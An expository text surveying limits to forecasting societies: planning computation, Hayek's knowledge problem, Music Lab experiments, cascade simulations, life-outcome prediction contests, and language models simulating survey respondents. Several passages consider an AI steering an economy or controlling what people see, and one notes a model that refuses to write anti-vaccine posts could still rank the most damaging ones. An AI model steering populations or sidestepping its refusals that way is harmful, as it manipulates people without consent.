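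Even these figures are probably too optimistic about hardware, because Shalizi doubts that economic problems divide neatly among many processors. But the formula gives a guaranteed upper limit on the number of steps, and a method that exploited special structure in real economies might need far fewer. The formula also leaves out fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs much the same whether it is full or nearly empty, so the planner has to decide whether to run it at all. Many such yes-or-no choices make the problem NP-hard in general.

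A forecaster needs very little of this computation, because it has to predict what people will do, not work out what would be best. An AI that wanted to direct a whole economy in detail would need more of it. Shalizi notes that other kinds of control, such as a central bank setting an interest rate and leaving everyone else to adjust, probably take much less computation. An AI could steer an economy in the same way.

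### What the computer would still need to know

Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning would hold even with unlimited computing power. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the relevant facts never exist in one place. Much of what people use in their work is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. He thought that such knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to treat unlike things as if they were the same, and the differences may be important to a decision.

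Computers now record much that was out of reach in 1945, including payments, stock levels and ships' positions, so the objection is weaker than it was. It still applies to facts that nobody records, and to facts that people discover only when something goes wrong and they have to find a substitute. Hayek thought that these constant adjustments, rather than random changes cancelling out, also keep economic totals so stable. Goods keep flowing because "B [steps] in at once when A fails to deliver". A forecaster can therefore often predict the total without knowing about A or B, but a simulation that tries to produce the total from individuals has to include their adjustments.

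In *The Computational Power of a Human Society*, Wolpert and Harper (2025) treat a society as a computer that uses knowledge from earlier generations to turn information about its surroundings into actions. They note that researchers can fit flexible equations to historical data without learning what a society computes, much as someone could rank digital computers as strong, moderate or weak without knowing what any of them was running. Their paper is exploratory and does not explain how to find a society's program. But the comparison shows why a faster machine is not enough, because simulating a computer also requires its program and the current contents of its memory. For a society, these are the rules by which people act and the present state of each person.

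Existing simulations include very little information about the present state of the people they model. If each of the 1,290 attributes in MatrAIx had eight possible values, a complete description of one person would take up about 480 bytes, whereas Izhikevich needed 10,000 terabytes to simulate one brain. Most of those 480 bytes are also invented. Invented people may be good enough for predicting a distribution if the population has the right mixture of attributes, but Li, Hao and colleagues matched the million descriptions they released to real statistics on only four attributes: age, region, gender, and whether people live in towns or the country. Better measurement would help, but in a chaotic system each tenfold improvement in accuracy extends the forecast by only a fixed amount.

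The rules have to come from data about behaviour. In one test of S²-MAS, a tax cut gave each household an average of 221 yuan, and YN-mini predicted that households would respond by spending 2,006 yuan less. Li, Wang and colleagues found that a larger network did not learn the rules better from the same data. They trained networks with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on the same 200,000 survey answers, and both predicted 74.1% of new answers correctly. Using four times as many answers raised the smaller network's score from 73.7% to 74.1%.

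## Repeated social experiments and the share of outcomes left to chance

Part of a social outcome may depend on chance, even when a forecaster has excellent data on everyone. This part is hard to measure because history happens only once. Critics can find reasons for a bestselling novel's success in the book itself, but nobody can check whether it would have sold as well if a different hundred people had read it first.

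Some social scientists have run the same small society several times with real people. They randomly assign participants to separate groups that start out identical. If the groups end up differing by more than random assignment would explain, the starting conditions did not determine the outcome, and a forecaster who knew only those conditions could not have predicted it exactly.

### The Music Lab

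Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran a repeated social experiment on a website called Music Lab. The 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, saw a list of 48 songs by bands so obscure that two music experts recognised none of them. They could listen to any song, rate it from one to five stars and download it for free.

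The website assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. A song's share of downloads in the independent group was the measure of its quality, so "quality" here means only how much this population liked a song when nobody could see what others chose.

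Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, the average difference between two songs' market shares, scaled to run from 0 (all equal) towards 1 (one song takes everything). For S songs with shares m that add up to 1, it is

G = (sum of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all i and j) / 2S

Four songs with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% have a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the difference in its market share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. If there were only three worlds and a song got 2%, 5% and 11% of downloads in them, the differences would be 3, 6 and 9 points, and its unpredictability would be 6 points. Two groups will differ a little even if nobody copies anyone, so the researchers also split the independent group randomly into halves, each about the size of a world, and compared those, repeating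 this 1,000 times.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and songs' shares of downloads differed more between worlds than between the random halves of the independent group. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second experiment strengthened the social influence by listing songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability rose further.

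In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) recalculated several results from the original data. The third row of the table shows the squares of their correlations, which are the R² values of the best straight-line predictions of success from quality.

| | Experiment 1, random order | Experiment 2, most downloaded first |
|---|---|---|
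| Rise in Gini coefficient over the independent group | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Correlation between a song's quality and its share | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| R² of a straight-line prediction from quality | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Correlation between a song's share among the first 30 participants and its later share | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Chance explains only part of the remaining variation, because the independent group measured quality imperfectly and the true relation between quality and success is curved. Still, quality clearly mattered less when the list put popular songs first. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

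The second experiment probably strengthened the effect of list position as well as social influence. People tend to pick songs near the top of any list, and Hashemi and colleagues found this habit among participants whose list was in random order. Some of the extra concentration may therefore come from the popular songs' position on the screen. Women also made up 36% of participants in the first experiment and 74% in the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this difference had much effect.

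### Cumulative advantage in an urn

The usual explanation for such results is cumulative advantage, in which early success attracts further success. A simple model starts with one red and one blue ball in an urn. A ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, and this is repeated many times. The colours could stand for two equally good songs, and each draw for a listener who copies one earlier listener.

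Suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one blue, and each ball drawn is put back along with another of the same color. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. After two draws the urn holds one, two or three red balls out of four, each with probability 1/3. After 98 draws it holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. From then on the red share changes little, but it settles at a different level in each run.

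Before the first draw, a forecaster who knows the rule perfectly can only guess a final share of 50%, which has an R² of 0. After watching n draws, the best forecast has an R² of n/(n + 2), which is 0.8 after 8 draws and 0.98 after 98.

The effect of steering also depends on its timing. Adding one red ball at the start, when the urn holds one red and one blue, raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%. Adding one when the urn holds 50 of each raises it to only 50.5%. A process can therefore be easy to influence at the start even if its outcome is impossible to forecast then.

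### Whether quality wins in the end

In the urn, red's chance of being drawn equals its current share. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that people usually copy each other less than this. A worse option can keep its lead only if the next person's probability of choosing it is at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but by chance 95% of the early choosers picked it. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and to popularity, 55% of the next group chooses A. If that group is as large as the first, A's overall share drops to 75%, 45% of the following group chooses it, and its lead keeps shrinking.

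Van de Rijt split the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking of songs with their ranking by quality. The correlation was higher in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment, it rose from 0.63 to 0.78 on average, and independent choosers would have produced about 0.79. In the second, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for independent choosers. Van de Rijt describes the correction as close to complete, which fits the first experiment much better than the second.

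Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment, in which 5,068 people chose between pairs of pictures, song clips, policy ideas and similar items. Participants saw false counts that gave the less liked option about 93% of the previous choices. The better liked option still ended up with a majority in all seven pairs. In another version, participants could choose only between the options that two earlier participants had picked, and if those two had picked the same one, the program chose it for them. The less liked option locked in for two of the seven pairs. Shops with limited shelf space and news media that cover whatever is already popular may restrict choice similarly. Van de Rijt also expects lock-in where an option's value depends on how many others choose it, as in a bank run.

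These results weaken the claim that copying lets anything win, at least when people can easily find the alternatives. But van de Rijt accepts that how successful a song became varied between worlds, and argues only that songs' ranking tends to follow quality in the long run. Forecasters often need to predict shorter-term outcomes, such as an election or a bank run, which may be over before any correction can happen.

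### Parallel worlds since Music Lab

Political opinions can also differ between parallel worlds. In 2019 Michael Macy and colleagues showed participants how earlier Democrats and Republicans in their world had answered policy questions. According to Hashemi and colleagues, differences in the early answers led the two parties' supporters to switch sides on some issues from one world to another. This suggests that which party takes which side of a new issue may partly be an accident, though an online experiment lasting a few minutes cannot show how long such an alignment would last.

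In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) let people change the products as well as choose them. In 128 separate markets, 1,008 participants picked a small black-and-white image from the 12 most recent ones, altered up to 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the market. The markets came in pairs that started from the same image, and only one market in each pair showed how often people had already built on each image. Showing popularity raised the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69. It also made participants alter the images less, so the starting image influenced later ones for longer. Later images therefore resembled earlier ones more closely, which helps a forecaster who already knows the market's history.

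The designers of a market can also make its outcomes more predictable. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, reports a 2017 experiment with science stories. Listing the stories by estimated quality instead of popularity made their success more predictable, even when people could see others' ratings. An AI that controlled what people saw might therefore predict outcomes better than one that only watched.

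Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with 168,480 simulated people, played by 13 language models. Each simulated person picked four of 48 new song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. When the list was in random order, all 13 models produced more unpredictable markets than humans had, and ten did when popular songs came first. With the small model Gemma 3 4B, everyone else's choices had a correlation of 0.998 with those of the first 30 simulated people, but only 0.12 with song quality.

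The more capable models generally copied less, and three of them produced slightly more predictable outcomes than humans did when popular songs came first. The comparison with humans is rough, since the humans heard music and the models read text. But it shows that a simulated society can overstate the role of chance if its simulated people copy too readily.

### Reposts on Twitter

Nobody can run a whole social network several times, so Martin and colleagues combined real data with a simulation. Their data covered 852 million posts that about 51 million Twitter users wrote in February 2015, all with links to popular English-language sites. They trained several kinds of model on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week. The aim was to predict, before anyone had reposted a message, how many reposts it would get.

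Information about the content gave an R² below 0.05, even including the link's earlier success. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding the average number of reposts that the user's earlier posts received raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 for the 183 million posts with complete data. That average alone predicted almost as well as all the information together.

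Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining variation is chance. But they had only crude information about content, such as the website, the subject category and a topic guessed from words in the title. A current language model could read both the post and the linked page, so it may now be possible to exceed 0.48.

Their simulation separates chance from missing data more directly. They built an artificial network of 7 million users, in which each person who reposts a message passes it on to each follower with a fixed probability. A message's quality is the average number of new reposts that each repost causes. They ran 1,000 cascades for every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of quality, 8 billion in all.

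The 1,000 cascades in each set share the same network, starting user and quality, so any differences between them come from chance. The predictability ceiling is the share of total variation that remains after removing those differences.

When every item had the same quality, set to match the average size of real cascades, the ceiling on predictive accuracy was about 0.93. When quality averaged 0.2 and typically varied by 15% of that average, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even though the predictions still used each item's exact quality.

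This happens because the success of better items is much less predictable. In a simple version where every user has the same prospects and the number of new reposts per repost follows a Poisson distribution, an item of quality q reaches 1/(1 − q) people on average, with a variance of q/(1 − q)³. At q = 0.5, the mean is 2 people and the standard deviation is 2; at q = 0.9, they are 10 and 30. A few high-quality items can therefore account for most of the chance variation in the system.

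Martin and colleagues next gave the predictor slightly wrong estimates of quality. With a true quality of 0.3, increasing the typical error from 20% to 30% of that value lowered R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. This further loss comes from poor data, so better measurement could recover it. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because every item had the same true quality, and a predictor that knew this could have ignored the faulty estimates without losing accuracy.

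The simulation does not show what the ceiling is for the real Twitter. A ceiling of 0.93 would leave 7% of the variation to chance, and better data and models could raise R² by up to 0.45 from the 0.48 achieved, whereas a ceiling of 0.60 would leave 40% to chance and allow a rise of only 0.12. The ceiling depends on how much the appeal of real posts varies, which nobody has measured directly. Martin and colleagues think that realistic ceilings are close to what they achieved. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) recommends the same approach for studying individual lives, and *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) uses a simulation of reproductive biology to estimate how much of the prediction error is due to chance.

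### How far these results apply to whole societies

Music Lab measured how much outcomes vary when a forecaster knows the songs and the population as a whole. Its eight worlds differed in who arrived and in what order. A forecaster who knew every arriving person's tastes, and how each would react to the counts, could have worked out much of what followed, as in the copying network whose rules and starting opinions are fully known. The experiment therefore cannot show what Salganik and colleagues conclude from it, that social influence inherently limits prediction whatever skill or information a forecaster has. Some of the variation may be chance and some comes from missing information about individuals, and more computing power alone would remove neither.

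The worlds were also very small. In the first experiment, people in each world made about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, so a few early choices could matter a lot. But the measured unpredictability stayed fairly stable as more people took part, and Salganik and colleagues expect influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, reviews and media attention. It is therefore hard to say whether the experiment overstates or understates the role of chance in those markets.

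When people choose unfamiliar songs or decide what to repost, copying others is easy and a bad choice does almost no harm. People deciding whether to move house or change jobs have stronger reasons of their own, and their choices may depend less on who happened to choose first. Even in Music Lab, showing the download counts concentrated downloads on fewer songs in every world, so a forecaster could have predicted that a few songs would dominate without knowing which ones.

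## Attempts to predict individual lives from large datasets

If people's larger decisions depend mostly on their own circumstances, detailed records of those circumstances should make the decisions predictable. Social scientists have tested this with some of their richest data on individual lives. Most predictions have been poor, and elaborate methods have rarely done much better than simple ones.

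### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents when the child was born and collected more data at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned teachers and the children, visited homes, and gave the children vocabulary and reading tests.

In 2017 the researchers had the age-15 answers but had not yet released them, so they held a contest to predict them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Each team received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. For half of the families, it also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit (passion and perseverance), the household's material hardship,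 whether the household had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken part in job training. The organisers scored the final entries on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

None of the 160 teams that submitted valid entries predicted any outcome well. The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and for grades, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. The typical error is only about a tenth smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone when R² is 0.2, and about a fortieth smaller when it is 0.05.

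The organisers also tried a regression with four variables an expert had picked: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age 9. This did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and combining them did not substantially improve accuracy. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that he was "really, really surprised", because he had expected machine learning and so much data to do better.

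A prediction with a low R² can still be useful, especially for rare events. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose a model picks out a tenth of all families, 22% of whom face eviction, compared with about 4% of the rest. Its R² is only 0.05, but a charity with money to help one family in ten could use the model to reach more than a third of the families facing eviction. The model is of little use for predicting what will happen to a particular family, since 78% of the families it picks out are not evicted.

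### Nearly five hundred outcomes

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore used the same study to predict 484 outcomes when the children were 15, from the child's height to whether the interviewer found the home dark inside. They had over 15,000 features to predict from. They used 2,121 families, half of the total, and kept the rest for a later check.

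Cantrell and colleagues trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, using 17 types of model with different settings and selections of features. With thousands of models, the one that scores best on the families used to choose it may have done so by chance, so they chose the best models on one part of the data and scored them on another.

The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than guessing the average. The table shows some of the most predictable outcomes, along with the R² of a regression that used a single automatically selected feature.

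| Outcome at age 15 | Winning model | One feature |
|---|---|---|
| Main carer married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Child's skin colour, as the interviewer judged it | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Most of these change slowly, so a forecaster can do well by assuming they will stay much the same. The winning model's median gain over the one-feature regression was 0.01, and only 0.06 even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. The gain was larger for height, where the regression's single feature was the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height relative to others at age 9 by hand, the regression matched the winning model's score of 0.62.

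Outcomes that combined several questions were somewhat easier to predict than others, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02, presumably because chance variation in single answers partly cancels out. The median was 0.11 for outcomes about parents and only 0.02 for those about the children. This gap also appeared for questions that were new at age 15, so it was not just due to researchers having asked the parents the same questions before.

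The whole run took 959 hours of computing, or about 40 days on a single machine. An AI company could easily run thousands of times as much computation. But if going from one regression to 15,160 models adds 0.01 to the typical R², training millions more models of the same kinds on the same families would probably add very little.

Other kinds of model might do better. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and did not try language models, life2vec (a network trained on life histories) or TabPFN (a network already trained on many other tables of data, so it needs less tuning for a new one). They also point out that 2,121 families is a small sample and that six years is a long time to predict ahead. American social services often use models to predict only weeks or months ahead.

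### Deaths in Denmark and births in the Netherlands

Government registers cover far more people than any survey. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues introduced life2vec, a transformer (the type of network used in language models) trained on the records of about six million people in Denmark. It treats a life like a text, representing each job, income, address or medical diagnosis as a symbol and putting the symbols in chronological order. One of its tasks was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It was right about 78% of the time, better than the other methods the team tried.

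That figure comes from a test group in which half of the people had died, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. In the real population, deaths at those ages are rare. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 people die within four years, and the model is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. It correctly flags 156 people who die but also flags 2,156 who survive, so only about 7% of the people it flags actually die. Predicting that everyone will live would be right 98% of the time. The model's predictions are still informative, because the people it flags die at more than three times the average rate, but "78% accurate" greatly overstates how certain a prediction about one person can be.

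Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues tested life2vec against other methods on a different outcome in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026). They organised a contest in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used registers of the whole population, with data on income, education, housing, family ties and more since about 1995. Others used a long-running survey that also covers health, values, relationships and plans.

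The contest used a score called F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who do have one. Recall is the share of people who have a child whom the model picked out in advance. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes to learn from | about 4 million | 987 |
| Share who had a child | 15% | 22% |
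| Precision of the best model | 55% | 91% |
| Recall of the best model | 64% | 66% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 of a simple demographic regression | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 from predicting a child for everyone | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

Among 1,000 people in the registers, about 150 had a child. The best model identified 96 of them and wrongly predicted that about 77 others would have one. Its predictions were correct for 87% of people, barely more than the 85% from predicting that nobody would have a child.

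Sivak and colleagues note that the best models scored three times as high as the demographic regression, which used facts such as age, sex, partner and existing children. This comparison exaggerates the gain because the regression predicted a child only when the probability was above 50%, which is rare, while several teams chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1. Even predicting a child for everyone gives a higher F1 than the regression, as the table shows.

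Newer methods made little difference. A fine-tuned version of life2vec and a language model given each person's records as text both scored 0.57, slightly below the winning model, which combined many decision trees. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether they intended to have a child, and when. A regression on this answer alone scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey models did better. Part of the survey's lead over the registers is due to its higher share of births, which raises F1. But when Sivak and colleagues tested the best model of each kind on the same people, the survey model, which used answers from nearly a thousand people, still made smaller errors than the register model, which used 25 years of official records on millions.

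To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose age, partnership and wish for a child determined everything except biological chance. Couples who wanted a child tried every month, with realistic chances of conception and miscarriage. Other births came from failed contraception. The ceiling depends on whether these make up 1% or 17% of all births, but the best models fall well short of it in either case. Sivak and colleagues think the ceiling is too high, because their simulated people never change their minds or lose a partner. However, better medical data might raise it by making some of the biological chance predictable.

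Other researchers are turning life histories into text for language models. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) does this to predict who will move house. The text format avoids the problem of official codes changing over the years. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on long-running surveys. They hope that information about people from the model's original training can make up for the surveys' small samples.

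### Missing information and imperfect learning

Sara McLanahan, who led the Fragile Families study, said after the contest that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables, as Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, reported. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, make the question more precise by dividing the average squared error into two parts:

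prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data, and it limits how accurate any prediction from that data can be. Learning error comes from the difference between a model's prediction for such people and their true average outcome.

Suppose four children have identical records but grade averages of 2, 3, 3 and 4. The mean is 3, and the squared differences from it are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average to an irreducible error of 0.5. If the model predicts 2.8 for all four children, the learning error is 0.2², or 0.04, and the total error is 0.54.

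Suppose the survey had asked one more question, and the answers separated the children with grades of 2 and 3 from those with 3 and 4. The two groups have means of 2.5 and 3.5, and the irreducible error falls to 0.25. But the model now has to learn two means from the same number of families. If it gets each one wrong by 0.6, the learning error is 0.36 and the total error rises to 0.61, so the extra information has made the predictions worse.

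This problem grows quickly with the number of questions. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a model with 1,000 variables and a term for each pair of them has 500,500 numbers to estimate. The Challenge provided data on 2,121 families for estimating them.

To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, favouring those whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted. One boy, whom they call Charles, attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. For one term, the one the survey asked about, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother then stopped him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered.

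No survey at age 9 could have recorded that term in the basement. In other cases, the information existed but nobody had asked for it. When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.04, but hers was 3.75.

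These stories are weak evidence about causes, because people can nearly always find an explanation afterwards, and another boy might have worked well in the basement. They are better evidence that the missing information differs from one family to the next. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. A survey that asked about every helpful neighbour and every basement would have far too many variables for any model to learn their effects from a few thousand families.

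### Whether anyone can know the ceiling

Yan and Rahal accept that some error may be pure chance, but they object to treating everything that today's data leave unexplained as irreducible, since more data could be collected. Someone could have asked about Lola's neighbour, for example. They point out that scientists have only recently become able to measure epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect which genes are active) on a large scale, and that other researchers have begun to predict people's lives from essays they wrote as children. They think life trajectories may one day be "trivial to predict". They worry that if the remaining error is treated as irreducible, governments will give up on policies that use predictions to prevent harm.

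Yan and Rahal disagree with Lundberg and colleagues mainly about how much to expect from new data, since Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a given set of data and accept that new variables can reduce it. Yan and Rahal mention life2vec among the new approaches that are starting to give high accuracy, but in the Dutch contest it did slightly worse than decision trees. However, the contest tested only one outcome, and its organisers had left out the most sensitive health records, which may be very useful for predicting deaths.

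Even if nobody can determine how accurate predictions could become, that is no reason to expect new data to help much. Some of the information that matters does not exist yet when the forecaster needs it. When Charles was nine, nobody had decided where he would do his schoolwork at fifteen. A forecaster would have had to predict that decision from its causes, and those causes from earlier ones, with errors that could grow at every step.

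### What much more data would change

An AI might have records of many more people than any of these studies had, but Salganik was unsure how much this would help. He told Maffeo and Rudin that he doubted more variables would make a big difference, because predictions using 13,000 variables were only a little better than those using four. With a million times more families, he said, "who knows?" A million times 4,242 is about 4.2 billion families, more than exist in the world. In the Dutch registers, the gains from adding people became marginal after about 100,000, although 4 million were available. With richer records, predictions might keep improving beyond that number, because there would be more to learn from each additional person.

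Collecting different information about each person looks more promising. Asking people about their plans improved the Dutch predictions more than adding millions of records did, and adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 for people who had both. An AI that talked to much of the population every day could learn about plans, quarrels and helpful neighbours that no register contains. This would help more with predicting things people decide for themselves, such as having a child or moving house, than with predicting layoffs and accidents.

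More recent information would probably help too. Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as forecasts reach further ahead, but say researchers still need to measure how fast. An AI that heard about the basement in the first week of term could have predicted Charles's grades much better than one relying on a survey from six years earlier. Such updates would help an AI steer events as they unfold, but would not help with a plan that depends on knowing today what Charles will do in six years.

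More computation could still help indirectly. A language model carries over knowledge from its original training, so it might need data on fewer families to learn what matters, which would reduce learning error. It cannot reduce irreducible error without new information about the people concerned. In the Dutch contest, held in 2024, the language model's general knowledge was not enough to beat the decision trees, but current models are far more capable.

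A forecaster of a whole society may not need to predict individual lives. Lundberg and colleagues note that researchers can estimate a group's average well even if its members differ greatly. But the contests do not show how well anyone can forecast such averages, because the teams could learn from outcomes in the same years they were predicting. Births in the Netherlands rose by about 6% in 2021 and fell by about 7% in 2022. Contestants could estimate the overall level of births in those years from their training data, but a forecaster in 2020 would have had to predict it.

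## Tests of language models as stand-ins for people

Most of the prediction models in the life-outcome contests had to learn how people behave from the records they received. A language model's training text already contains many accounts of people arguing, shopping and voting. If that text supplies the rules of behaviour missing from those records, a forecaster could test a policy on simulated people. In comparisons with real people, these simulations predict quite well which of several messages will change average opinion most, but are poor at predicting a particular person's answers. So far they are also an unreliable guide to what groups do over several rounds.

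### Making a simulated person

The cheapest method is prompting. The researcher describes a person, such as a 58-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, adds the text and question a participant would read, and asks the model for that person's answer. A longer prompt can represent a real individual by including the transcript of a long interview with them or their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Researchers call the result a digital twin.

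Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself by training it further on records of what people did. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama, an open model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses Centaur in a review of how researchers validate such simulations. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new participants and on experiments left out of its training. They concluded that it can simulate behaviour in any experiment that someone can describe in words, but later tests do not support that conclusion.

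### Average responses to a message

Most tests concern treatment effects. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show a message to a randomly chosen half of the participants and then ask everyone the same question. The treatment effect is the average answer of those who saw the message minus the average answer of those who did not. A simulation makes the same comparison with simulated participants.

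Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects, and used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to simulate the participants. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 for 476 effects. A straight-line prediction with that correlation has an R² of 0.72, far higher than any result in the contests on individual lives.

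Because GPT-4 might have memorised published results, the researchers looked separately at experiments that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended. The correlation for these was 0.90 in the earlier version and stayed high in the *Nature* version, so memory cannot explain the result.

However, the predicted effects were too large, around twice the size of the real ones according to the economist Steve Bickley. Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be too large. If GPT-4 predicts that two messages will raise support by 6 and 2 points and the real effects are 3 and 1, it has ranked the messages correctly, but a campaign that relies on these predictions will expect twice as many converts as it gets. A forecaster who knew that the predictions were consistently twice too large could halve them, but the size of the exaggeration may differ for a new kind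 of message.

GPT-4's predictions also correlated less strongly with the results of a second collection of 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that test many treatments at once. Across the 606 effects in these studies, the correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone.

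Someone trying to steer people's behaviour may need only a correct ranking. An organiser with twenty draft messages wants to know which one works best, and can measure the size of its effect after sending it. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested a harmful use of ranking, asking whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing set.

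Simulations can also produce effects that do not exist. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in which Ziyan Cui and colleagues repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models in place of people. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in humans. Finding an effect in a simulated experiment is therefore weak evidence that it exists, unless the forecaster already has some reason to expect it.

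In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that language models' ratings matched human ratings significantly less well, although the drop varied between models. A society facing a new policy is in a situation nobody has described before, so performance on familiar scenarios may overstate how useful a simulation would be.

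A forecaster can ask a model directly for the size of an effect, without simulating anyone. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested this on 889 effects from 39 papers whose results first appeared in 2026, using models whose knowledge ended before then. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, or about half a point on a school test where pupils' marks have a standard deviation of 10 points. Some errors were much larger, which raised the root-mean-square error to 0.148. The forecasts did substantially better than two simple rules, predicting no effect and predicting the average effect in other papers. This is better evidence of accuracy than the small median error, because many effects in economics are also small.

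### Realistic answers can hide wrong effects

If a policy has never been tried, researchers have no real effects to compare with the simulated ones. They usually check instead whether the simulated people give realistic answers in general, which can mislead. Suppose 50% of real people support a tax, and a message raises that to 53%. One simulation gives 60% without the message and 63% with it. Another gives 51% both times. The second simulation is much closer to the real answers, but only the first gets the effect of the message right, because it overestimates support by 10 points in both cases and the error cancels when one figure is subtracted from the other.

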